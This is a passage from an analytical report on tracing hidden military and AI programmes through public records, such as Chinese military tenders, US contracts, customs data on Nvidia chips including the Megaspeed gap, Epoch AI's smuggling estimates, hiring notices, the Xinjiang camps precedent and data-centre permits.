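Nvidia rejects the idea that its chips matter to the PLA. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told the New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA has requested. He also said China has enough chips of its own for all its military needs, "with millions to spare". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk.

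Rizzo's figure is about right for companies that train the most advanced models, but it is the wrong comparison for most of these requests because a buyer can run a very capable model on a single server, as the eight H20s show. In *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs*, a Bloomberg report on H200 requests from laboratories with military ties, Bloomberg Economics analyst Michael Deng calls the quantities "research lab-scale" but thinks one such server is enough to adapt an open Chinese model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

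Costello replies to Nvidia by asking how many of its advanced chips in PLA hands the company would consider acceptable. That is a fair question about export policy, but it does not show that the PLA depends on Nvidia and could not do the same work without it. Some evidence supports Nvidia. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis expects Huawei to make millions of chips in 2026, and the PLA has awarded contracts to companies that advertise their use of Huawei chips. Many of the documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology.

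The records do show a preference for Nvidia's chips. Military buyers kept requesting them after the controls had made them harder to get, and some lowered their technical requirements or turned to new suppliers to obtain them. One likely reason is that much AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Several of the tenders in the Jamestown study required compatibility with it. A few buyers may have had a different motive, such as taking the chips apart to look for weaknesses. Comparing how often the PLA requests Nvidia and Huawei chips for the same kind of job, year by year, would test dependence better than counting Nvidia requests alone.

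The PLA can also benefit from American chips without buying any. McFaul and Bresnick point out that DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so a military unit that installs one of those models benefits indirectly. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the US House committee on China, wrote in a letter that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help. Counting the chips in military tenders misses this contribution. But by that standard everyone who uses a DeepSeek model depends on Nvidia, so this dependence is little evidence about the PLA in particular.

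Most participants in this dispute have a stake in it. Nvidia wants to sell to China, WireScreen sells data about Chinese companies, and McFaul and Bresnick argue openly for tighter controls. Nvidia's dealings with its own distributors also remain unclear. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that about a fifth of Nvidia's partners in China had tried to supply blacklisted or military-linked buyers, and Nvidia did not answer questions about how it checks them. (The Wire China shares a founder with WireScreen.)

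The dispute is partly a distraction for someone looking for dangerous AI programmes, because a cyber unit that attacks hospitals is just as dangerous whether its model runs on Huawei or Nvidia chips. If the PLA does switch to domestic chips, searches for Nvidia's product names will find fewer and fewer of its projects. That decline could look like a success for export controls even though the projects have not changed.

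### American contract records

The United States publishes its purchases more systematically. Federal agencies post tenders on SAM.gov and report awards to a database that anyone can search at USAspending.gov. The Department of Defense also announces contracts of $7.5 million or more on the day it awards them.

On 16 June 2025 the US Department of Defense announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. OpenAI was to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", with completion expected in July 2026. A month later the department made agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, also for up to $200 million each. The ceiling of OpenAI's agreement is more than a third of the value of all the priced Chinese awards that McFaul and colleagues found in two years. But the department committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the start, so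 an analyst who treated the ceiling as spending could overstate it by a factor of a hundred.

The description is also vaguer than many Chinese tenders. "Warfighting" could cover anything from planning fuel deliveries to choosing targets. OpenAI's announcement gave examples including health care for service members, analysing purchasing data and cyber defence, but a company naturally chooses examples the public will like. The PLA's tenders had to attract unfamiliar bidders, whereas the American department was announcing a deal with a company that already knew what the department wanted.

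Other American purchases are visible only through subcontracts, in which the government pays one company and that company pays another. Tech Inquiry, a non-profit run by the former Google researcher Jack Poulson, searched for these subcontracts, and NBC News reported the results in 2020. Since 2016 Microsoft had received more than 5,000 subcontracts from work for the military and federal law enforcement, Amazon more than 350 and Google more than 250. A search of the main contracts for "Microsoft" would miss its subcontracts. The Chinese resellers who supply Nvidia chips create the same difficulty.

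Delays and secrecy also limit what the records show. The Department of Defense's contracts appear in the public database 90 days after the award, to avoid revealing the pace of military operations. This delay matters little for studying suppliers but a lot for early warning, because a company could install a server and adapt an existing model on it in that time. Agencies do not report classified contracts to the database.

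These gaps are more likely to include dangerous purchases than harmless ones. An office buying AI to break into a foreign power grid has a strong reason to hide the purchase, unlike one buying a chatbot for its personnel department. Finding forty contracts for chatbots and none for cyberattacks would therefore be only weak evidence that a military has no AI cyberattack programme.

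## What customs records show about AI chips

Customs records begin when goods cross a border, which is later than tenders and awards. They also cover private companies, which own most of the world's AI chips and have no general duty to publish what they buy.

### One server's paper trail

According to the technology site 3DTested, Nvidia supplied chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Aivres then sold 32 server racks, each with 72 chips (2,304 in all), to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. A Chinese AI start-up rented the computing power.

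A rack like these goes through roughly five stages.

1. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that sits beside them, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Memory from South Korea passes through Taiwanese customs, but the processor has not yet crossed a border.

2. A factory mounts the finished chips on circuit boards. If the factory is abroad, the chips leave an export record in Taiwan and an import record at the other end.

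3. An assembler builds the boards into servers and the servers into a rack. The rack may travel straight from an Asian factory to the customer even if the seller is American, in which case American export data would not include it.

4. The buyer or an agent declares the rack on arrival, with its value, description and HS code and the names of the parties. If the country lets data companies have its declarations, an outsider is most likely to find the rack here.

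5. A lorry takes the rack to a data centre, where engineers install it and customers log in. Neither the address of the data centre nor the name of the Chinese tenant need appear in customs data.

The HS code changes along the way, as the chip becomes part of something larger.

| Goods | HS code | What else the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers for phones, cars and washing machines |
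| Memory chip | 8542.32 | Memory for any electronic device |
| Circuit board carrying AI chips | 8473.30 | Most other computer parts and accessories |
| Graphics card or similar unit | 8471.80 | Sound cards and other add-on units for computers |
| Complete server | 8471.50 | Office servers and many desktop computers |

None of these codes covers AI chips alone, and a graphics board can end up under either 8473.30 or 8471.80. Someone who searched only for 8542.31, the obvious code for a processor, would miss every chip that arrived inside a server.

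The free-text description is therefore often more useful than the code. If two declarations both use code 8471.50, but one describes the goods as "server" and the other as "GB300 NVL72 compute tray", only the second identifies an Nvidia product. An analyst can use the model name to count the chips and convert them into H100-equivalents.

Descriptions can mislead about quantity, though. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is working with a cloud company to install about 500 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each, or roughly 36,000 chips in total. A declaration of "500 units" could therefore mean 500 chips or 36,000. The price would show which, because the hardware cost more than $2.5 billion, about $5 million a system, and no single chip costs that much.

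The importer or its agent writes the description of the goods, and can simply write "computer parts". National totals omit descriptions. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) relays a calculation from official Taiwanese data that Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia makes) in April 2025, and $6.45 billion in the first four months of the year. Some observers suspected that the chips were going on to China, but Malaysia was also building many data centres, and the totals don't show how many chips stayed in the country.

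### Megaspeed's imports

Shipment records name buyers, which allowed a closer check of one company, Megaspeed. The Singapore cloud company split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to customers including Alibaba. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used records from the data company ImportGenius to trace nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that the United States had already sanctioned for supplying China's military.

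Bloomberg then added up Megaspeed's imports in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. According to Thairath Online's account of the analysis, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding and November 2025. The hardware contained about 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time.

Chip accounting compares such a figure with what inspectors can find:

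unexplained chips = imported − installed − in storage − re-exported or scrapped.

Public figures exist only for the first two terms on the right. Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites and, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), catalogued servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs. That leaves 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, uncatalogued. At Megaspeed's average price of about $33,800 a chip, they were worth some $1.7 billion. Epoch AI converts them to 111,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two and a half hours.

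The difference is less certain than either count. If each count could be wrong by up to 10%, the imports would lie between 122,400 and 149,600 and the installed chips between 77,400 and 94,600. The difference could then be anything from about 28,000 to 72,000.

It is also not entirely clear what the 86,000 measures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, gives a different account of a 50,000-chip gap in Bloomberg's later reporting. In this version, Nvidia gave American officials a count of its hardware partners' sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 chips too low. Both accounts could be true, because if Nvidia's list of Megaspeed's purchases was incomplete, its staff could have found every chip on the list and still missed 50,000. An incomplete list would not be surprising, since Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through other companies (Tom's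 Hardware, *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*).

At least five explanations would fit a gap of this kind.

| Explanation | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The chips were in storage | Boxed servers whose serial numbers match Megaspeed's purchases |
| They arrived after Nvidia's visits | Import dates later than the visits |
| Customs records counted some chips twice, as they moved between Malaysia and Indonesia or replaced faulty ones | Matching export or repair records |
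| Megaspeed passed them to another company outside China | A contract, and the chips at that company's site |
| Someone diverted them to China | Export records, or chips in China with Megaspeed's serial numbers |

Late arrival could explain a good part of the gap. Stanciuc reports that Malaysian records show at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, reaching Megaspeed in November 2025. If the 136,000 chips include these, and Nvidia made its visits before they arrived, about 32,500 chips would remain unexplained.

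There is also some evidence that chips are being stored. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Republican Senator Cotton (2025) cites the New York Times investigation, which reported that American officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. But a company would keep chips in boxes whether it was waiting for electricity or waiting to ship them to China, so the boxes barely help to distinguish the two.

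Nvidia's answers have not resolved the discrepancy. In mid-November 2025 it said that its checks had found everything in the right place. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Counting boxes would not be enough to settle the matter, because the defendants in a separate smuggling case, over servers from the American company Supermicro, allegedly staged warehouses for inspectors.

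Nvidia has also said that it found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, according to Crypto News Navigator. C4ADS, the non-profit that worked on Pakistan's nuclear trade, examined Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys all relevant laws.

The November 2025 imports appear to conflict with Nvidia's statement that it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia also says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements, but 17,544 chips would be a large number of replacements for a company that had imported about 136,000. A server maker might have supplied the chips without Nvidia's knowledge, but the customs record alone wouldn't show whether that happened.

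The case is still open. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice said that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had checked the company in person with Singaporean officers in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. A week later, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, and that there are no known criminal charges against Megaspeed. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the listing blocks chip sales, because the rule lacks a common footnote on foreign-made goods. Commerce says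 that other rules already cover those goods.

Malaysia is checking whether any chips that entered the country left it lawfully, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. An audit that listed serial numbers and locations would supply the missing data.

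The American investigation was already under way when newspapers began to use public customs records, so the records did not start it. But they gave outsiders a number to compare with Nvidia's assurances, which outsiders could not otherwise have tested. Even proof that the missing chips were diverted would not show that a dangerous programme used them.

### Fifty shipments to Hong Kong and China

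Import records can show a surplus of chips in one country. To show diversion, an analyst also needs evidence of where the chips went next. In September 2026, C4ADS reported finding trade data on 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total.

The average shipment was worth $268,000. At about $31,000 for an H100, that would buy eight or nine chips, roughly one server. All 50 would come to about 430 chips, less than 1% of the number unaccounted for at Megaspeed. (The mix of chips and the prices on the declarations could change this figure a good deal.)

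These shipments are better evidence of diversion than Megaspeed's gap, because each record lists both a restricted product and its destination. They still need checking, because an exporter might have had a licence or been returning a faulty server for repair.

The shipments that analysts find are also likely to come from careless exporters, because the declaration must be detailed enough to identify the chips, and smugglers have a strong reason to keep it vague. C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The study also doesn't show that Vietnam, India and Malaysia are the main routes, because analysts can find a route only where shipment records are available.

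### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China

Epoch AI's April 2026 report estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate is meant to cover undetected smuggling, but it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

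Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China. A smuggled chip normally goes through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch AI listed the diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for half of this computing power and Megaspeed for 39%, so the total depends heavily on two unproved cases. Megaspeed's share is the 50,000-chip gap from the customs records.

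Epoch AI then makes two corrections. It reduces the total because some allegations are false or exaggerated and some chips never reached China. For Supermicro it counts servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, and for Megaspeed it allows for the possibility that no chips went to China at all. It then increases the total to cover smuggling that nobody caught, by dividing by an assumed detection rate:

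total smuggled = confirmed smuggling ÷ share of smuggling detected.

The detection rate has a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, although one of the report's notes gives the upper end as 60%. The median result for this route is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, which implies roughly 130,000 after the first correction (530,000 × 0.25). If the 130,000 is held fixed, the result depends heavily on the detection rate.

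| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

The same evidence thus supports totals that differ by a factor of eight. Epoch AI based its median partly on studies of tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33% is. It argues that detection should be higher for chips than for some other illicit trades because catching one smuggler exposes that smuggler's earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Analysts could estimate how much a search of customs records detects by checking the records for shipments uncovered by other means. If investigators later uncovered 100 smuggled shipments, and public records had contained recognisable traces of 20 of them, the search method would have a detection rate of roughly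 20%.

The resale route needs no such detection rate. Epoch AI multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each sells, following an earlier study by Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling mostly between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI assumes that such sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, so the total smuggled that year would be about 146,000. A few very large sellers could raise that total a lot. For the whole period, this route gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

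Epoch AI averages simulated results from both routes, so the combined range is narrower, relative to its middle figure, than the range from either route alone. An overestimate from one route may cancel an underestimate from the other, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. Several cases appear on both lists, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. Both routes also rely on much the same journalists and prosecutors. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

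Even so, there is little doubt that chips have been smuggled on a large scale. Even the low end of the range is 290,000 H100-equivalents, and other analysts have reached broadly similar figures. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 by the end of 2025.

Chinese tenders, by contrast, reveal almost none of the smuggling, so an analyst who relied on them alone would greatly underestimate China's access to American chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 280,000 chips during 2025. If half of them arrived in the second half of the year, C4ADS found about one restricted chip in tenders and awards (56 in total) for every 2,500 smuggled in that period. The periods don't match exactly, because C4ADS's count runs to mid-January 2026. The count also covers only universities and research institutes, whereas private companies probably bought most of the smuggled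 chips.

The estimate stops at the end of 2025, and the trade has changed since. Some Chinese buyers may now be able to get H200s legally, and investigators are still finding older routes. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300 chips, 17 times the rough total for C4ADS's 50 shipments.

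### Who owns the world's AI chips

An analyst can start with all the AI chips in the world and subtract those with a known owner, instead of counting the chips that went missing on the way to China. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to an owning company. It attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to known smaller companies and unknown owners.

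If the total is right, all the organisations outside the named companies, in China and elsewhere, can together own at most about 4.5 million of these chips. A secret project could not have bought ten million without causing a visible shortfall in the accounts.

That ceiling is far too high to rule out a dangerous programme. A cluster of 10,000 chips could do a large training run but would be only 0.2% of the remainder. If factories had made 1% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, the extra 202,000 could supply twenty such clusters without appearing in the total. The method therefore works best for detecting very large projects, which would probably be visible in other ways too.

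Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large sites. For most of the rest, an inspector could learn a company's name from the accounts, but not which building to visit.

### What a balanced account leaves out

Even if an analyst knew the owner and address of every chip, they would still not know who was using it. The systems that ByteDance is installing in Malaysia came from Aivres, and the buyer was a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud. A customs record of the sale might name both of those companies but not ByteDance. Inspectors could account for all 36,000 chips while a Chinese company used their computing power, equivalent to about 90,000 H100s (at Epoch AI's implied rate of about 2.5 for each B200).

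American rules long allowed this kind of rental. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Exporters and data centres must now investigate their customers, which should produce better records of who rents what, but governments will hold those records and outsiders will not automatically see them.

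The rule also makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. ByteDance could use the same chips to recommend TikTok videos or to train an advanced language model, and only the first would fall under the exception. The customs declaration would be identical in both cases, and also if someone renting the chips used them to plan cyberattacks.

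Chips that China makes for its own use do not appear in customs data, because a Huawei processor can go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre without crossing a border. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and domestic production combined. Customs records can help to count the imports, which include about 220,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia's H20, a chip that China could import legally for a time.

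An analyst can estimate how many AI chips China could make in total from its imports of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. If each chip needed six stacks of memory and China had imported 600,000 stacks, it could have made at most 100,000 chips from them. The actual total could be higher, because Chinese companies may hold older stocks of memory or make some of their own, or lower, because many chips fail during manufacture. Memory imports also don't show which laboratory or military unit receives the chips.

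## What hiring notices show

Customs records track hardware, but usually not as far as the data centre. Job advertisements describe the people who will work there and sometimes what they will do. Employers have to be specific enough to attract suitable applicants, much as PLA buyers do to get useful bids.

The required skills are often the most informative part of a hiring notice. An employer who only runs existing models has little use for someone who has trained a model across thousands of chips, so a request for that experience suggests a large training project. The listed workplace can connect a company to a site. A security clearance requirement indicates secret work nearby, though payroll clerks in a secure building may need clearance too. Employers also mention equipment, because good candidates care about it. The number of advertised jobs shows roughly how much a team is growing,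 but some new hires replace people who left, and one advertisement may cover twenty vacancies. The date shows when the employer wanted staff, which may be months before the work begins.

Job advertisements can also reveal a customer. *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities*, by the video surveillance publication IPVM, describes how IPVM learned from job advertisements that the Chinese camera maker Hikvision was working on a paramilitary base project. A recruitment agency had posted the advertisements for Hikvision. They disappeared soon after IPVM asked Hikvision for comment, but IPVM had archived copies.

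### A laboratory with eight H200s

A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertises that his laboratory owns eight Nvidia H200 chips for research on AI models, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent* (2025). Each detail in the advertisement can be interpreted in more than one way.

| Detail | Natural reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
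| A professor is advertising | He wants students or staff for academic research | The laboratory also does contract work for other organisations |
| The laboratory "owns" the chips | They have arrived and are in use | They belong to the university, and several groups share them |
| There are eight | The laboratory has one server | He is counting only the chips that newcomers may use |
| They are H200s | Somebody obtained them despite American controls | He is exaggerating to attract applicants |
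| They are for AI model research | The group adapts or tests models | The phrase covers almost any work with AI, including military work |

Reuters explains that the number of advanced chips at a Chinese university affects whom it can recruit, so the professor has a reason to boast. But a false claim would be awkward once the new students arrived. The advertisement is therefore better evidence than a tender that the university has the chips.

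Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the full DeepSeek-R1. They calculate about as fast as eight H100s, which is too slow for a large training run on these chips alone, but they could still support important research. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100s.

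Ordinary academic research is still by far the most likely explanation. Researchers at several Chinese institutions used four H200s to train a model that detects AI-generated images. A list of required skills would help more than another count of chips. A requirement for experience with radar images, for example, would make military work more likely, although weather researchers use radar too.

### The camps in Xinjiang

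The strongest precedent for using hiring notices comes from research on detention in Xinjiang, a region in western China. In 2017 reports emerged that China was detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims there without trial. In February 2018 a Chinese consul general replied that "we do not have such an idea in China". Zenz (2018), in *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang*, compared that denial with the paperwork of Xinjiang's local governments.

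The first relevant job notices date from May 2017. The city of Karamay advertised 110 posts at four "centralized transformation through education classes", and 248 police posts at police stations and re-education bases. Other places advertised for "training centre" staff but often asked for no degree, skill or teaching experience. They frequently preferred former soldiers, former police officers or people with strong ideological conformity. Kuqa County recruited 60 training-centre staff in the same intake as its police, and Qitai County wanted 200 assistant police for its centre.

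Hiring guards would have been weak evidence on its own, since Xinjiang was recruiting police for many other purposes. The lack of teaching requirements was harder to explain. A vocational school would need teachers who knew a trade, but Shayar County wanted some of its teachers to have degrees in law or Chinese, which suited political instruction better. Zenz (2019), in *Brainwashing, Police Guards and Coercive Internment*, later found a county budget for 212 teachers and 435 security guards.

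Construction tenders supported the same conclusion. Zenz collected 73, worth 682 million yuan (about $108 million), nearly all issued from March 2017, when Xinjiang published new rules against religious extremism. Many specified watchtowers, barbed wire or reinforced doors. Some looked ordinary on their own. The Jamestown Foundation's *List of Government Bids Related to Re-Education Facilities* includes a 2016 project with a teaching room, a dining hall, a guard room and a generator room in 498 square metres.

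AFP's *Inside China's internment camps* (2018) drew on more than 1,500 tenders, budgets and official work reports, and counted at least 181 facilities. One local department in Hotan had bought 2,768 police batons, 550 electric cattle prods and 1,367 pairs of handcuffs. A county in the same area ordered 194,000 Chinese-language practice books. Few schools need handcuffs, so that purchase is better evidence of a camp than the books are. The books would suit either a school or a camp that taught Chinese, so they mainly indicate size.

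Satellite images showed that some of these places existed. In July 2015 a site outside the town of Dabancheng was only sand. By April 2018 it held a compound with a two-kilometre wall and 16 watchtowers. A tender from July 2017 requested heating for a "transformation through education school" somewhere in the district, and the BBC concluded in 2018 that this was almost certainly the compound. Analysts at the aerospace company GMV examined 101 suspected sites for the BBC and rated 44 as highly or very highly likely to be secure facilities, but they could not tell what the sites were for.

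The images and documents were not wholly independent, because researchers had used documents to decide where to look. BuzzFeed News started its satellite search from a few dozen known camps, some of which a student had located through tenders, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Its journalists then looked for similar sites, so they may have missed camps of a different kind. The images were still direct evidence of watchtowers at the sites they showed, however those sites had been found.

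Former detainees could explain what happened inside. One told the BBC that guards beat people who ran too slowly in a camp exercise yard that is visible from space. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom said they had been detainees or staff in its facilities. None of those sent to the centres described being free to leave. OHCHR judged that placement there was a deprivation of liberty. China says that people attended freely and that the centres closed in 2019.

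The job notices could not show how many people China was holding, or even how many staff it employed, because the camps evidently hired most staff in other ways. Zenz's 2018 estimate ranged from several hundred thousand detainees to just over a million. The higher figure came from a leaked security document.

China stopped denying that the centres existed and in October 2018 gave them a basis in regional law. Officials also made the records harder to find, and some replaced part of the centres' name with asterisks, which search engines cannot look up. CNN's *From cover-up to propaganda blitz* reports that many tenders and announcements later vanished and only a small proportion survived in archives, though the deletions were inconsistent. China also imposed sanctions on Zenz. AP's *China Tightens Up on Info After Xinjiang Leaks* (2019) describes officials destroying documents after newspapers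 published classified papers. Some restrictions, including an order to move camp data to offline computers, had begun a month earlier.

Exposure may also have changed policy. According to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published some of the leaks, the political scientist Jan Švec argues that the exposure helped push China to dismantle part of the camp system. Švec acknowledges that the threat of sanctions and a reduced fear of terrorism may also have played a part.

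An AI programme would be harder to find through hiring notices. The authorities in Xinjiang needed to hire large numbers of people quickly, and the jobs did not require rare skills. *Recruiting Loyal Stabilisers* notes that a state organisation which runs farms and towns in Xinjiang often advertised on government and university websites elsewhere in China. An AI laboratory may need only a few hundred specialists, whom it can approach privately. The camps' notices also contradicted the official claim that the camps were schools, because they sought twice as many guards as teachers. Advertisements for AI engineers would not contradict an AI laboratory's account of its work. Notices would be more revealing if a company claimed to make medical software but kept hiring people to break into industrial control systems.

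### Safety teams and weapons teams

Even that parallel has an innocent reading, because medical companies hire hackers to test their own security. AI companies similarly need people who understand the threats they test for. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to lead its work on measuring and reducing severe risks from its models, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Such a team needs people who understand how someone would make a pathogen more dangerous, so that they can judge whether a model's advice on doing so is useful. Someone trying to build a biological weapon would look for many of the same people.

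If 60% of safety teams and 60% of weapons teams advertise for a virologist who can work with language models, a team of either kind is equally likely to place such an advertisement (a likelihood ratio of 1). The advertisement therefore shows only that the employer takes biology seriously.

The duties listed in a hiring notice distinguish a safety team from a weapons team better than the skills do. A safety team might ask for someone to design tests, write safeguards and publish results, while a weapons team would eventually need people to produce or deliver an agent. But the weapons team could copy the safety team's wording and describe the real duties only at the interview. Outside evidence that the safety team exists, such as published tests or former employees who describe its work, would be harder to fake.

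In December 2025 the US Army announced a career field for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning, with the first places open to serving officers who wanted to transfer. This shows that the Army expects to need such people for years, but not what any particular officer will work on. An armed force that retrains its own staff also doesn't need to advertise each post to civilians.

### Specialists who fall silent

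A secret project may be revealed when its experts disappear from public view. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger, and reported it in an American journal. In 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and saw that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

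Flerov was right that the Americans were working on a bomb. The silence in the journals was strong evidence because physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in the first year after its discovery, and several well-known researchers were unlikely to have lost interest at the same time. But American physicists had begun withholding their papers in 1940, mainly to keep the results from Germany, and the Army didn't take charge of the bomb project until two years later. The gap in the journals therefore revealed secrecy before there was any large weapons programme to hide. Soviet spies had also reported on British atomic research in 1941, so Stalin's government did not depend on Flerov's inference.

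When researchers stop publishing, it is weaker evidence in AI than in other fields because companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. OpenAI left the model's size and training methods out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. A researcher who stops publishing may have joined such a company, founded a start-up or moved into management. It is more notable when several co-authors stop at the same time, but they may all have joined the same start-up.

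### Keeping track of AI researchers

Some proposals call for governments to monitor the specialists directly. Scher discusses this as a way to enforce an international ban on certain AI research. Intelligence agencies might use financial records to detect hiring by a suspected project, and inspectors could interview researchers about their work. Such monitoring is at least conceivable because there are perhaps tens of thousands of relevant people in the world.

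Watching for researchers who leave their jobs and stop publishing would still produce many false alarms. Suppose governments followed 30,000 researchers and 100 of them joined a secret project. If 80 of the 100 left their jobs and stopped publishing within a year, and 10% of the other 29,900 did the same for ordinary reasons, governments would have 3,070 people to investigate. Only 2.6% of them would be in the project. Bank records or interviews could narrow the list, but using them would seriously intrude on the privacy of nearly 3,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

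Public advertisements would probably become less useful under a ban, since an illegal project would recruit privately. Scher also suggests sting operations in which the authorities pretend to recruit for such a project. An outsider who saw one of these fake offers might report a secret laboratory that did not exist.

People inside a project can explain its purpose, which is hidden from anyone who has only their job titles and absences to go on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective. Scher's model is an American scheme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money may not be enough in a dictatorship. After the Xinjiang leaks, a Uyghur linguist in exile told AP that the authorities had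 detained his wife's parents and siblings, although as far as he knew they had no part in the leaks. Scher proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers' families as well, but that helps only relatives who can leave the country.

The automation of AI research could make all this tracking less valuable. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement takes effect. Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But a developer can copy an AI system that does research without advertising a post, paying a salary or removing a well-known scientist from public view. Smaller models can run on ordinary consumer hardware, so the computers may not be conspicuous either.

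## Programmes that leave few public records

A programme that buys only from suppliers it already knows, or needs very little equipment, may publish almost no tenders or job advertisements. The private companies that build the most capable AI models don't have to publish tenders, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's AI supercomputers had outpaced those of governments and universities. Outsiders can start tracking these companies by looking at the data centres that house their chips.

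### How researchers find a data centre

In the United States, a company that wants to build a large data centre must apply to local authorities for permits, which typically cover construction, water and air pollution. Air permits are especially informative because they cover the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts. An application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often the site's address, owner and number of planned buildings. Tax agreements and announcements by electricity grid operators can provide more details. Companies also publish information voluntarily. For example, Crusoe, the developer of a site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, gave the site's power capacity and number of AI chips in a 2024 report.

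Epoch AI combines such documents with satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a process with roughly four steps.

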